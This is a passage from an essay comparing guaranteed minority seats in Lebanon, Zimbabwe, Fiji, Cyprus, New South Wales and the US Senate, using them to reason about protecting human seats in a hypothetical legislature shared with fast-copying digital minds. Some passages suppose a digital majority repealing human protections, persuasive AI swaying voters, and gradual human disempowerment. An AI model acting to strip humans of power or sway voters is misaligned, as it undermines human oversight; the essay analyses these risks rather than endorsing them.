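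Lebanon has no recent census, so every figure for its religious communities is an estimate. Annahar reported an estimate by Information International, a Beirut research firm, that Christians made up 30.6 per cent of 5.5 million nationals, 1.3 million of whom lived abroad. The firm used population figures for 1932 and 2006 and voter numbers from 2018. Cultural Atlas gives 32.4 per cent for 2020. Both figures exclude refugees, who can't vote.

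Christians and Muslims have 64 seats each, so a Christian's representation relative to a Muslim's is the Muslim population divided by the Christian population. The firm's estimate gives 69.4 / 30.6, or about 2.3. The table also includes a figure of 40 per cent that the political scientist Elizabeth Picard used in 1997.

| Estimate | Christian share | Christian seats in proportion, out of 128 | Seats per Christian (seats per Muslim = 1) |
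|---|---|---|---|
| Picard, 1997 | 40% | 51 | 1.5 |
| Information International, 2018 | 30.6% | 39 | 2.3 |
| Cultural Atlas, 2020 | 32.4% | 41 | 2.1 |

Christians thus have between 13 and 25 more seats than they would if seats were proportional to population. The Shia are among the groups that have fewer. The firm estimates that they are 31.6 per cent of nationals, but they have 21 per cent of the seats.

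A difference of a few points between estimates isn't surprising. *The Population of Lebanon* explains that the civil registry usually records people in their place of origin, even if they now live elsewhere in the country or abroad. Emigrants therefore remain as hard to classify as they were in 1932.

Lebanese governments have deliberately avoided a census. Country Studies attributes this to the delicate sectarian arrangement and to fears among Christians, especially Maronites, that proof of a Muslim majority would cost them their privileges. Rafic Hariri, a Sunni prime minister, is said to have reassured Christians that Muslims had "stopped counting". Sunni and Shia leaders may also prefer not to know the results, because their communities have 27 seats each and a census would show which was larger.

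Lebanese politicians know roughly how large each sect is, since the electoral rolls record each voter's sect. But they have avoided an official figure that would create pressure to act.

### Who elects the Christian members?

Lebanon fills its reserved seats through joint electorates, as India does, so voters of every sect in a district help choose all its members. Until 2018 each voter could vote for as many candidates as the district had seats, so the largest community could often decide who won the seats reserved for smaller ones. In 2009, for example, the single seat for six small Christian churches was in a Beirut district where about 65 per cent of registered voters were Sunni.

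Jaulin cites Picard's finding that the electoral boundaries used in 1992 and 1996 let Muslim voters elect most of the Christian members. Christians had half the seats, which were supposed to let them block laws, but as a community they had lost that power. Many Christians had boycotted the 1992 election because Syrian troops were still in the country.

In 2013 parliamentary committees approved a bill under which each sect would elect only its own deputies, but the full parliament never passed it. A 2017 law instead introduced proportional representation in 15 districts. Each voter now chooses one party list and can give a preference vote to one candidate on it. According to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Final Report* (2018), the law also replaced party-printed ballots with official ones, which made the vote more secret, and voters abroad took part for the first time.

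Suppose a district has four Sunni seats and one Maronite seat. Its 75,000 Sunni voters support one list and its 25,000 Maronite voters another, and both lists include candidates from both sects. Under the old rule, the Sunni voters could fill all five seats. Under the 2017 law, their list wins four and the other list wins one. Officials then rank all the candidates by preference votes and assign seats in that order, skipping anyone whose list or sect has no seats left. If the Maronite voters all prefer the same Maronite candidate, and no other candidate gets more preference votes, that candidate takes the Maronite seat.

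The Sunni voters could still capture the Maronite seat by giving 26,000 preferences to the Maronite on their own list. But the other list would keep its one seat, so one of its Sunni candidates would enter parliament. The larger group would therefore give up a Sunni seat to win the Maronite one, which it did not have to do before.

Reserving seats this way would help humans less than it seems. Suppose a 100-seat assembly is elected as one district, with 30 seats reserved for humans. If human voters' lists won a tenth of the vote, they would get about 10 seats. At least 20 of the human members would then come from lists that digital voters supported.

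### The election Lebanon postponed

Lebanon was due to elect a new parliament in May 2026. On 9 March, with Israel bombing Beirut's southern suburbs and about 800,000 people displaced, parliament voted 76 to 41, with four abstentions, to extend its own term by two years. Kayssi (2026) reports in *An Extension Under Fire* that nobody at the session thought the election could take place on time, but that the three main Christian parties wanted a shorter delay. Members suggested two, four or six months, and one party leader proposed a year as a compromise. The speaker, Nabih Berri, put only the two-year extension to a vote.

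The 64 Christian members could have stopped it by all voting against it, because a tie isn't a majority. But it received 76 votes and there were only 64 Muslim members, so at least 12 Christians must have supported it. Because of that split, holding half the seats protected the Christian parties' position no better than holding 30 seats would have.

Long extensions of parliament's term are common in Lebanon. The parliament elected in 1972 sat until 1992, and the one elected in 2009 sat until 2018. On 7 April, the Constitutional Council unanimously upheld the latest extension but said it should be shortened if conditions allowed, according to International IDEA's *Parliamentary elections postponed by two years until 2028* (2026).

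Reform has moved slowly since. In October a parliamentary subcommittee took up draft electoral laws, some of which would create the senate promised at Taif. Naharnet's *Bou Saab after electoral law session* (2026) reports that the Lebanese Forces, one of the main Christian parties, refused to discuss a new system until the country had settled what to do about Hezbollah's weapons, and wanted an early election under the existing law. On 1 December the cabinet approved a bill to introduce a quota for women, as the social affairs minister announced in MTV Lebanon's *السيّد*. The bill would add this quota to a parliament that already assigns every seat to a sect.

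### Did the fixed shares keep Christians safe?

On a favourable reading, the fixed seat shares protected Lebanon's Christians. They fell from about half the population to a third and emerged from the civil war divided and exhausted, but their share of seats fell only from 54.5 per cent to 50. They also kept the presidency, though with weaker powers.

The failures of Lebanon's government had more to do with the rules for cabinets and presidential elections, and with a party that had its own army, than with the number of Christian seats, although critics blame the guarantee for letting conflict build up and then disabling the government. Lebanon had no president from May 2014 to October 2016, or from October 2022 to January 2025, because parliament couldn't elect one. In 2006 Shia ministers left the cabinet in a dispute that ended only after street fighting in 2008, when a deal in Doha gave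 Hezbollah and its allies enough ministers to block major decisions.

Scholars disagree about how much demography matters. Arnon Soffer, an Israeli demographer, argued in 1986 that it was central to Lebanese politics and that the division of power no longer matched the population. Picard thinks this obsession with demography is misguided, because Lebanon isn't governed by majority rule and adjusting a ratio wouldn't fix its political system.

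Picard's argument about the war is stronger. Even if Christians had already fallen to 40 per cent of the population by 1975, a Christian then had only 1.8 times as much representation as a Muslim. The disparity is now greater, yet it has not caused another civil war.

A likely reason is that no community has a majority. Shia, Sunnis and Christians are each a little under a third of nationals, by Information International's figures, so Shia and Sunni leaders have both wanted Christian allies. The EU Election Observation Mission describes two rival alliances that formed after Hariri's assassination in 2005. Hezbollah led one and the mainly Sunni Future Movement led the other, and both included large Christian parties. Humans could hope for similar treatment only while digital minds were split into rival groups of roughly equal size.

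### If one side doubled every month

Lebanon's leaders had decades to renegotiate the seat shares and succeeded once. If humans and digital minds held equal shares of seats and started with equal populations, and the digital population then doubled every month, the population imbalance would match Lebanon's in about five weeks and reach about a thousand to one after ten months.

If the founders of a shared legislature justified the human share of seats by a head count, as Lebanon's did, the ratio would be out of date almost immediately because digital minds can be copied so quickly. Refusing to hold a census wouldn't hide the change, because the digital parties could see their numbers in every election result. The founders would need to justify the human share by something that copying doesn't change, such as humans' dependence on food and air.

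In 1943 Lebanon's Muslim leaders accepted a ratio of seats that was supposed to last until the next census, and they had reason to feel cheated when the census never came. Digital minds who accepted a permanent human share would know from the start how unequal it would soon become, so humans and digital minds would at least find it harder to mislead one another.

Khoury and Solh, who made Lebanon's National Pact in 1943, were both dead by the time civil war began in 1975, and most of the young men who fought that year were born after the pact. But if a digital mind agreed to guaranteed seats for humans and then copied itself a thousand times, every copy would remember agreeing, and some might feel bound by that. A newly trained AI would have no such memory, so a party that wanted to abolish the human seats would have reason to train new minds instead of copying old ones.

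## How did once-dominant minorities lose their guaranteed seats?

White Zimbabweans lost their guaranteed seats in 1987, five months after the constitution first let parliament abolish the seats by a majority rather than a unanimous vote. Indigenous Fijians lost theirs in 2013 under a constitution issued by a military government, although nearly all of Fiji's soldiers were indigenous. Both groups were closer to humans' position than Māori or Lebanon's Christians, because they secured their guarantees while they still had a lot of bargaining power.

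### The Lancaster House terms

Zimbabwe was called Rhodesia until 1980, and its white government had declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule. After a long guerrilla war, the two sides and Britain agreed on a constitution at Lancaster House in London in December 1979, when whites were about 3 per cent of the population. Politicsweb's *Zimbabwe's founding constitution* reproduces the terms. A separate white roll, which included Asian and mixed-race voters, elected 20 of the 100 members of the House of Assembly, and those 20 members chose 10 of the 40 senators.

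For seven years after independence, only a unanimous vote of the House could change these arrangements, so a single white member could save the seats. After that, 70 votes were enough. The Senate could delay an amendment for 180 days but could not stop it.

The bill of rights had the same protection for ten years. It let the state take land only for certain purposes, such as settling farmers on under-used land, and only if it paid prompt and adequate compensation, which the owner could move abroad. This mattered because roughly 6,000 white farmers held about two fifths of the country's land.

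### What did the white members do with their seats?

In 1980 the Rhodesian Front, the party of the former prime minister Ian Smith, won all twenty white seats, fourteen of them unopposed, according to The Commonwealth's *The Organisation and Conduct of the Election*. Robert Mugabe's party, ZANU-PF, won 57 of the other eighty, enough to pass ordinary laws without the white members' votes.

Mugabe included two white ministers in his first cabinet, and over the next few years most of the white members left Smith's party to sit as independents. But in 1985 white voters still preferred Smith's party, now called the Conservative Alliance, which won 15 of the 20 seats. According to International IDEA, it won them with 18,000 votes, while ZAPU, the main black opposition party, needed more than half a million to win the same number of seats.

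Mugabe was furious. He told a rally that "the enemy of yesterday is still the enemy today" and threatened to tear up the constitution, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Whites warned as polling begins*. This was unfair to many white voters, since about two fifths of the just over 30,000 who voted had rejected Smith. Mugabe soon dropped his white agriculture minister, Denis Norman, but he left the seats alone. The unanimity rule protected them until 1987, and he also had to avoid damaging an economy that depended heavily on whites, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Mugabe implement changes outlined for Zimbabwe?*

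There is little evidence that the seats changed government policy. Smith himself said in 1987 that the white members "could never influence government", though they could tell the government what worried white people (Los Angeles Times' *Zimbabwe Moves to Limit Whites’ Role*). The House had suspended him two months earlier for calling sanctions against South Africa stupid. White farmers probably had more influence through their output than through their members of parliament.

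### Seventy votes

The seven years ended in April 1987, and in June the government announced a bill to abolish the white seats. ZANU-PF had 67 members, three short of the 70 it needed to pass the bill. The white members held 19 seats and ZAPU held 13, so together they had more than the 31 votes needed to block it.

No such alliance formed. Smith's government had detained ZAPU's leader, Joshua Nkomo, for ten years, and ZAPU was negotiating a merger with ZANU-PF while the police harassed its members. In August the House passed the bill with no votes against, and the Conservative Alliance abstained. The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe whites lose special political status* reports that four white independents brought the total to 70, although ZAPU could probably have supplied the missing votes. Critics suspected that some independents had an understanding with ZANU-PF that they would return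 under the new system, according to the same newspaper's *Zimbabwe ready to end reserved seats for whites*.

The amendment took effect on 21 September, according to *Constitution of Zimbabwe* (2005). In October the remaining 80 members of the House filled all thirty vacancies in the two chambers, and ZANU-PF had enough votes to choose whomever it liked. The US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1987* counts 15 black and 15 white replacements, all with the ruling party's support. Whites still sat in parliament, but they owed their seats to the majority. In December ZANU-PF and ZAPU agreed to merge, and Mugabe became an executive president.

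### What happened to the farms?

The property clause's special protection lasted three years longer than the seats. In December 1990, eight months after that protection ended, parliament let the government take any farmland for resettlement and barred courts from ruling that the compensation was unfair. Most white farmers still kept their land for another decade.

Mass seizures of white-owned farms began in 2000, after Mugabe lost a referendum on a new constitution and many white farmers backed a new opposition party. That April, parliament voted to let the government seize the farms and to make Britain liable for compensation, The Independent reported. A 2005 amendment took away landowners' right to appeal, according to The Independent's *Zimbabwe votes for final steps to seize white farms*. JURIST's *Zimbabwe legislators approve controversial constitutional reforms* (2005) reports that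 the amendment also stripped people without full citizenship of the vote. Some white Zimbabweans had already lost their citizenship under a 2001 law against dual nationality, as had many black farm workers with parents from neighbouring countries.

The white seats could not have stopped the 2000 amendment, because the ruling party then held almost every seat. The 2005 amendment passed more narrowly, by 103 votes to 29 in a parliament of 150, where it needed 100. After the white seats ended, the constitution had let the president appoint twenty members himself. If white voters had still been filling those twenty places, the 2005 amendment would probably have failed, but most of the farmers had already lost their land by then.

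In 2020 Zimbabwe's government agreed to pay about 4,000 former farmers $3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements, but nothing for the land itself. By October 2026 it had paid about $508 million, with $12.6 million in cash and the rest in bonds, according to The Zimbabwean's *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (2026). A government spokesman put the total at $521 million (ABC Color's *Zimbabue pagó cerca de 521 millones de dólares a granjeros blancos* (2026)). About 400 white farmers now reportedly work in joint ventures with black landholders, some on their parents' old farms.

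### Fiji's seats by ethnic group

Fiji is a less close parallel to the human case. Britain governed it until 1970, and Indo-Fijians, most of them descended from labourers the British brought from India, gained the vote more than thirty years before indigenous Fijians did. But indigenous Fijians owned more than four fifths of the land, their chiefs ran much of local government, and they made up most of the army. They were also a minority by independence, with 42 per cent of the population at the 1966 census, when Indo-Fijians were 51 per cent.

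The table shows how four constitutions divided the seats in the lower house and how many senators the Great Council of Chiefs nominated. "Others" covers seats for Europeans, Chinese and people of mixed descent and, from 1990, a seat for the island of Rotuma.

| Constitution | Indigenous Fijian seats | Indo-Fijian seats | Others | Open to any group | Total | Chiefs' senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
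| 1970 | 22 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 52 | 8 of 22 |
| 1990 | 37 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 70 | 24 of 34 |
| 1997 | 23 | 19 | 4 | 25 | 71 | 14 of 32 |
| 2013 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | No Senate |

Under Fiji's 1970 constitution, voters on separate rolls for each group elected 27 members. All voters together elected the other 25, though each of those seats was also reserved for a particular group. Indigenous Fijians got 42 per cent of the seats, which matched their share of the population. Europeans and other small groups gained most, with 15 per cent of the seats for about 7 per cent of the people.

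The chiefs' veto gave indigenous Fijians stronger protection. Under the 1970 constitution, a bill to change any of the main laws on indigenous affairs and land needed three quarters of all members in each house. If such a bill affected indigenous land or customs, it also needed the votes of six of the chiefs' eight senators, so three of them could stop it. The 1997 constitution required nine of the chiefs' fourteen, so six could stop a bill. Both versions let the chiefs protect land without blocking other government business. A human chamber with a veto on listed subjects could work in much the same way.

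### Two armies' worth of coups from one army

In April 1987 a coalition that drew most of its votes from Indo-Fijians won 28 of the 52 seats. Its leader, Timoci Bavadra, was indigenous. A month later Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka led soldiers into parliament and overthrew him in the name of indigenous rights. Yet the chiefs' veto was still in force, so Bavadra could not have changed the land laws without the support of their senators. The guarantee had protected the land, but it had not kept indigenous leaders in control of the government, which many of them also wanted. When politicians from both sides agreed to share power that September, Rabuka staged a second coup.

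The 1990 constitution gave indigenous Fijians a majority of the seats, put every voter on an ethnic roll and reserved the office of prime minister for an indigenous Fijian. Many Indo-Fijians emigrated. Rabuka, by then an elected prime minister, negotiated a compromise with the Indo-Fijian opposition leader, Jai Ram Reddy. A review commission recommended opening 45 of 70 seats to candidates and voters of any group. Parliament, whose members all held ethnic seats, agreed to open only 25 of 71.

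Voters punished both men for the compromise. In the 1999 election, Reddy's party won no seats and Rabuka's won eight. Mahendra Chaudhry became the first Indo-Fijian prime minister. A year later, armed indigenous nationalists, including some soldiers, held him and other members hostage in parliament for 56 days. The army took over and did not restore him to office.

In December 2006 the army's indigenous commander, Frank Bainimarama, overthrew an indigenous-led government that he accused of corruption and of favouring the plotters of 2000. His regime abrogated the 1997 constitution in 2009 and abolished the Great Council of Chiefs in 2012. The 2013 constitution removed the ethnic seats, the Senate and the veto. It still barred the permanent sale of indigenous land, but an ordinary majority could now change the rules for using that land. In 2021 parliament let tenants mortgage their leases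 on indigenous land without the consent of the board that manages it. Police detained several opposition politicians who had criticised the bill.

The chiefs have since regained some influence. Rabuka returned as prime minister in December 2022, and his government restored their council, the Bose Levu Vakaturaga. In September 2026 the government introduced a new constitution that would entrench the council's role (Rabonu, 2026, *Bose Levu Vakaturaga role entrenched in Constitution*). According to Fiji Sun's *Constitution Review 2026* (2026), the council would name 14 of 23 senators, a larger share than in 1997, and constitutional amendments would need two thirds of each house, or three quarters for entrenched provisions. Eight of the chiefs' senators could therefore block any amendment, and six could block a change to an entrenched provision. The lower house would have no ethnic seats.

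The bill passed its second reading on 2 October with the 35 votes it needed (fijivillage's *Constitution Bill passes second reading with required 35 votes* (2026)). By the end of the month, two of the governing party's coalition partners had refused to support it as drafted, according to Naimatau's *Constitution vote hangs in balance* (2026). The bill would keep the 2013 constitution's immunity for people who took part in the coups.

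### Did the seats buy time?

Zimbabwe's unanimity rule delayed the abolition of the reserved seats. Mugabe wanted to abolish them in 1985 but waited until the law allowed it. Meanwhile, many whites left, and their number fell from more than 200,000 in 1980 to between 100,000 and 120,000 by 1987. Those who wanted to leave could go to South Africa or Britain, but humans would have no such refuge if digital minds outnumbered them everywhere.

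Indigenous Fijians were a majority of the population by the time they lost their reserved seats, so they could win a majority of seats without them. Their share had reached 57 per cent by 2007 because Indo-Fijians emigrated and had smaller families. Humans can't expect their own share to grow in the same way, because the longer they kept their reserved seats, the more time digital minds would have to copy themselves.

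Fiji also shows that a protected group can't rely on an army of its own members to preserve its guaranteed seats. Indigenous soldiers enlarged the guarantee after 1987 and later abolished it, and each time their commander decided what indigenous Fijians needed. Humans who kept control of the armed forces in a shared state would face the same risk from their own generals, and would also give digital citizens good reason to build their own force.

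### Would alliances have saved them?

Zimbabwe's whites lost goodwill by voting as a bloc for Smith, but this probably didn't bring forward the repeal of their seats. In May 1980, before the new parliament opened, a minister had already announced plans to renegotiate the seats (The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe swears in its parliamentarians* (1980)). The white independents took a friendlier approach, but it didn't save the seats, and four of the independents voted to abolish them. They had tried to ally with ZANU-PF, which gained from repeal. Only ZAPU had enough votes to help whites block it, and after the war ZAPU had little reason to do so.

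Most Europeans in Fiji made a better choice by supporting the Alliance Party, which indigenous chiefs led and which governed from 1970 to 1987. Their extra seats helped keep the party in power, so it had a reason to preserve them. But after the 1987 coups, a constitution written to secure indigenous control cut these groups' share of seats by almost half.

Humans' most useful ally would be a digital party that also feared the largest digital party, and they would need to win its trust before the guarantee came up for repeal. Separate electoral rolls make this harder, since white voters and both of Fiji's main communities turned against representatives who had worked with the other side.

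### How much can two cases prove?

Zimbabwe shows that a majority can obey an entrenched rule for years and then lawfully repeal it at the first opportunity. Fiji shows that a group's own army can take away its guarantee. Two cases are too few to show how often reserved seats fail, especially since both were chosen partly because their guarantees failed.

Both were also British colonies with bitter disputes over land. Black Zimbabweans had lost much of their land to the people the seats protected, and many had fought a war to get it back. Digital minds might have no comparable grievance, or a worse one if humans had owned them and deleted them at will.

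The link between losing seats and losing property is uncertain. Zambia reserved 10 of 75 seats for Europeans at independence in 1964 and had dropped them by the 1968 election, but its white farmers never faced mass seizures like those in Zimbabwe.

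## Can the guarantee be put beyond a majority's reach?

Zimbabwe's white seats were safe only until a seven-year bar on repeal ran out, so the founders of a shared legislature would want protection with no expiry date. They could write this into law, as in New South Wales, where a parliamentary majority has needed voters' approval to abolish the upper house since 1929. But Cyprus had even stricter rules in 1960, and its power-sharing government lasted little more than three years.

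### How strong is each legal method?

A constitution can entrench a clause by requiring a supermajority, a referendum or the consent of the group it protects to amend it, or by banning amendment altogether. The table shows what seventy united digital members, backed by nine tenths of all voters, would need in order to abolish thirty human seats.

| Rule for abolishing the seats | What the digital majority would need |
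|---|---|
| Two thirds of the assembly (67 votes) | Only its own members |
| Referendum of all citizens | Only its own voters |
| Three quarters of the assembly (75 votes) | Five human members |
| Consent of most human members | Sixteen human members |
| Referendum of human citizens | More than half of the humans who vote |
| Ban on amendment | A way to remove the ban, or judges who ignore it |

A referendum protects humans better than a members' vote only if all its voters are human. Fifty million voters would be much harder to bribe or threaten than sixteen members, although persuasive AI systems might sway many of those voters. The founders could require both a referendum and a members' vote.

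According to *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, courts in India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil can strike down an amendment that touches a protected subject. But a ban on amending the seat guarantee would also stop humans from changing it themselves. If they one day wanted to trade ten seats for a veto over food taxes, even a unanimous assembly couldn't lawfully agree to it.

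### Repealing the protection first

Suppose Article 1 of a constitution reserves thirty seats for humans, and Article 2 requires the consent of most human members to change Article 1. 67 votes can change any other article, including Article 2. The seventy digital members can then legally repeal Article 2 first and Article 1 afterward.

Australian legislatures have repealed two-thirds requirements by ordinary majorities. Loveland (2023), in *Assessing the Legitimacy of Referendums as a Vehicle for Constitutional Amendment*, explains that the New South Wales constitution of 1855 required two thirds of all members of both houses to approve any change making the appointed upper house elective. An ordinary Act removed that requirement two years later, and nobody in either house objected that the Act needed a larger majority. In 1908, Queensland's government also repealed a two-thirds rule by ordinary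 majorities, then passed a law that let a referendum override the upper house.

The remedy is to add a sentence to Article 2 that applies it to itself. Changing either article then requires human consent, and Article 2 doesn't need an Article 3 to protect it. However, Roznai (2014) observes that most of the world's unamendable clauses don't cover themselves, and that in practice they can be amended. In 1989, for example, Portugal's parliament removed collective ownership of the main means of production from the constitution's list of unamendable principles.

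Even when the rule protecting a guarantee also protects itself, a majority can still change who gives the required consent. South Africa's constitution of 1909 let parliament take away a person's vote because of race only if two thirds of both houses, sitting together, agreed, and Loveland notes that changing this rule required the same majority. In 1951 the National Party government tried to take mixed-race voters in the Cape off the common roll by an ordinary Act, but the courts struck the Act down. The government then enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, filled it with supporters and won the two-thirds vote in 1956. It had also enlarged the highest court, which upheld the result.

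For the same reason, Article 2 would have to cover the number of human members, the definition of a human, the human electoral roll and the court that hears disputes about them.

### The upper house that Jack Lang couldn't abolish

Jack Lang, the Labor premier of New South Wales, tried to abolish the state's upper house, the Legislative Council, before losing office in 1927. His conservative successor, Thomas Bavin, expected him to return and try again. In 1929 Bavin's government added section 7A to the state constitution. Under this section, a bill to abolish the Council or alter its powers could not go to the governor for royal assent until voters had approved it in a referendum. The same rule applied to any bill repealing section 7A.

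Hardly anyone in parliament thought this would bind a later majority. Lang called the bill "so much waste paper", and Bavin's attorney-general conceded that another parliament could repeal it. After Labor won 55 of the 90 lower-house seats in 1930, both houses passed one bill to repeal section 7A and another to abolish the Council. Opposition members let the bills through the Council so the courts could test the section.

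Arthur Trethowan, a member of the Council, sued to stop the bills from reaching the governor. He had to sue, among others, the Council's president, Sir John Peden, who had written most of section 7A. Trethowan won by four judges to one in the state's Supreme Court and by three to two in the High Court of Australia. Lang's government then appealed to the Privy Council in London and lost again.

The Privy Council decided *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932) under a British Act of 1865, which let a colonial legislature change its own constitution provided it did so in whatever "manner and form" existing law required. Section 7A's referendum requirement was existing law, so parliament had to follow it even to repeal it. The two dissenting judges in Australia had argued that a referendum can't be part of lawmaking, because voters can't debate or amend a bill.

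The judges could hold the state parliament to section 7A because a British statute ranked above the parliament's own laws. A shared state would have no such statute, so its constitution would have to make plain that a bill passed without the required human consent is not a law.

The referendum rule also worked politically. In 1961, after the Council had blocked another Labor bill to abolish it, the government put the question to voters. According to the Parliament of New South Wales' *History of the Legislative Council*, 57.6 per cent chose to keep it. The Press' *N.S.W. Votes To Keep Upper House* (1961) reports that even Lang urged them to do so. Labor increased its majority at the next election, which means many people must have supported the party without wanting abolition. Digital citizens might split in the same way if they valued a human chamber as a check on their own leaders, but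 only a referendum confined to humans would keep the result from depending on their goodwill.

### Equal votes in the US Senate

Under Article V of the US Constitution, three quarters of the states can ratify almost any amendment, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Small states obtained this exception near the end of the 1787 convention. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 152*, the delegates rejected a proposal by Roger Sherman by eight votes to three, and he responded by moving to strike out Article V. Gouverneur Morris then offered the present wording. James Madison wrote that "the circulating murmurs of the small States" had prompted it, and nobody spoke against it.

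The exception in the US Constitution that protects each state's equal vote in the Senate doesn't expressly bar its own repeal, so it may be open to a two-step repeal. Three quarters of the states would delete it by one amendment and take away Wyoming's senators by a second. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Article V* first suggests that this might be possible, because the exception seemed subordinate to the general power to amend, but then leans towards treating the two as equal in rank. The Heritage Foundation argues that only the unanimous consent of the states could remove the exception. The best argument for that view is that small states would have gained nothing from a promise that the other states could delete, and the best argument against it is that the drafters could easily have barred repeal in the text.

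No court has had to decide whether a constitutional amendment could end the states' equal representation in the US Senate, partly because thirteen states can defeat any amendment and far more than thirteen benefit from equal representation. Humans would be a single group facing a single majority, so leaving the question open would be too risky for them.

Equal votes also lose value if the chamber loses its powers. An amendment could arguably remove the Senate's power to reject bills while leaving every state with two senators. Section 7A closed that gap in New South Wales by covering the Council's powers as well as its existence.

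### Cyprus, 1960 to the present

Greece and Turkey settled the main terms of Cyprus's constitution in Zürich in 1959. Britain, which ruled the island, and the leaders of the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot communities accepted them in London, but Cypriots never voted on them. At independence in August 1960, about 77 per cent of the population was Greek Cypriot and 18 per cent Turkish Cypriot. Voting on separate rolls, Greek Cypriots elected 35 members of the House of Representatives and Turkish Cypriots elected 15. The Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president could each veto laws on foreign affairs, defence and security, and Turkish Cypriots were to fill 30 per cent of civil service posts.

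Laws on taxes, municipalities and elections needed a majority of the Greek members voting and a majority of the Turkish members voting. Eight Turkish members could therefore defeat a tax that the other 42 members supported. The constitution also made 48 articles unamendable, in whole or in part, and these contained the main terms from Zürich. Amending anything else required the votes of two thirds of the members from each group.

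The first deadlock in Cyprus was over taxes. The colonial tax laws needed renewal, and the Turkish Cypriot members used their votes to press the president, Archbishop Makarios, over delays in filling the civil service quota and setting up separate Turkish municipalities. They agreed to a short extension but blocked a longer one in March 1961, and the laws lapsed. Makarios told officials to keep collecting. In December the Turkish Cypriot members defeated an income tax bill, so each community's chamber taxed its people instead. The planned army never formed because the vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, vetoed a scheme for mixed units.

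On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen changes to the constitution. They would have abolished both vetoes and the separate majorities, merged the municipalities and courts, and reduced the Turkish quotas to match the population. Several concerned unamendable articles, so the two communities couldn't have made those changes lawfully even if they had agreed. Turkey rejected the proposals in December. Fighting broke out in Nicosia on 21 December. It killed several hundred people over the following months, and about 25,000 Turkish Cypriots fled to enclaves. Turkish Cypriot ministers and members left their posts. Greek Cypriots call this a withdrawal, while Turkish Cypriots say violence drove them out.

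Without Turkish members, the House could not lawfully pass a tax or hold an election under a new law, and no lawful amendment could solve the problem. The House legislated anyway. In 1964 it merged the two highest courts, which the constitution kept separate, and the new Supreme Court upheld the merger in *Attorney-General of the Republic v. Mustafa Ibrahim*. The judges relied on a doctrine of necessity, which lets a state depart from its constitution in an unavoidable emergency if it has no other remedy and the measure is proportionate. The measure may last only as long as the emergency, which in Cyprus has continued for more than sixty years.

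Turkish members tried to return in 1965. The speaker, Glafkos Clerides, told them they would have to accept the laws that the House had passed without them, including the end of separate majorities, and they did not return. In 1985 the House enlarged itself from 50 seats to 80 and kept 24 for Turkish Cypriots, which preserved their 30 per cent share. The 24 seats were still empty after the election of May 2026. For decades the few Turkish Cypriots living in the government-controlled south couldn't vote for the House, because the constitution put them on a Turkish electoral roll that no longer operated. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Cyprus on this point in *Aziz v. Cyprus* (2004), and Cyprus changed the law in 2006.

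Cyprus also had foreign guarantors. In a 1960 treaty, Greece, Turkey and Britain promised to uphold the constitution's basic articles, and each could act alone to restore them if the three couldn't agree. British troops policed a ceasefire line in Nicosia from the end of 1963, and United Nations peacekeepers arrived the following March. Turkey prepared to invade in June 1964 but held back after the American president, Lyndon Johnson, warned against it. Ten years later, Greece's military rulers backed a coup against Makarios. Turkey invaded, citing the treaty, and Britain declined to join in. Turkish forces occupied more than a third of the island and have never left, and none of the guarantors restored the constitution.

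Many Greek Cypriots had fought for union with Greece, which the constitution forbade, so a milder veto might have failed too. But two features made the breakdown more likely. The tax veto allowed a dispute about something else to cut off the state's tax revenue, which a rule continuing last year's taxes would have prevented. And the unamendable articles ruled out any lawful compromise, which later helped the judges conclude that there was no alternative to breaking them.

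### What makes a majority obey?

New South Wales obeyed its courts and Cyprus didn't, although both had precise legal texts. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, explains such differences by arguing that limits on a government last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that the people in power do better by respecting them. Usually that is because citizens would act together against a breach. Acting together is hard, since a breach may hurt one group and benefit another. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate the half-life of a democratic constitution at sixteen years.

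A simple calculation shows what this means for human seats. Suppose that abolishing the seats would let the digital majority cut payments by 40 coins a month for each of 100 million humans, saving four billion coins. Humans might respond with strikes that cost the majority L coins a month, and the majority puts the probability of that at p. It has reason to respect the guarantee only if

p × L > 4 billion.

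If a strike would cost ten billion and has a one-half chance of happening, the expected cost is five billion, so the seats are safe. Suppose machines then replace most of the strikers and the cost of a strike falls to two billion. The seats are no longer safe even if a strike is certain, although the constitution has not changed.

The wording of the guarantee affects whether digital citizens would defend it. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution has to lower the stakes of politics, give citizens a clear signal of when to resist, and adapt over time. A clause that protected only humans would give digital citizens a poor signal of when to resist. If the same clause also protected small digital parties from deletion, those parties would have a reason to object when the majority attacked any part of it.

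The US Senate once gave the slaveholding South a guarantee that the Constitution did not mention. *American Civil War Project* (Weingast 2002) describes this "balance rule", which kept the numbers of free and slave states equal so that each side could block national laws in the Senate. The two sides reached eight states each by 1796, and Congress then admitted states in pairs until 1850. The rule protected the atrocity of slavery for two generations because the South could break up the country. It failed after immigration made the North outgrow the South and northern voters became less willing to continue it. Eleven of the fifteen slave states then seceded.

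Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) conclude in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* that limits on majorities make a constitution more stable when they protect groups with the power to disrupt it. Humans would have that power when digital minds first got the vote, because humans would own the power stations and command the police. The theory gives much less reason to expect the guarantee to survive once humans had lost that power.

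### When a state no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose that power without anyone setting out to take it. Governments serve people partly because people vote, but also because governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do the work and generate the revenue, a government loses much of its reason to educate people or listen to them. If machines also replace police and soldiers, no human officer can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue while voters lost influence over the important decisions, and thirty human members could keep their seats but decide very little.

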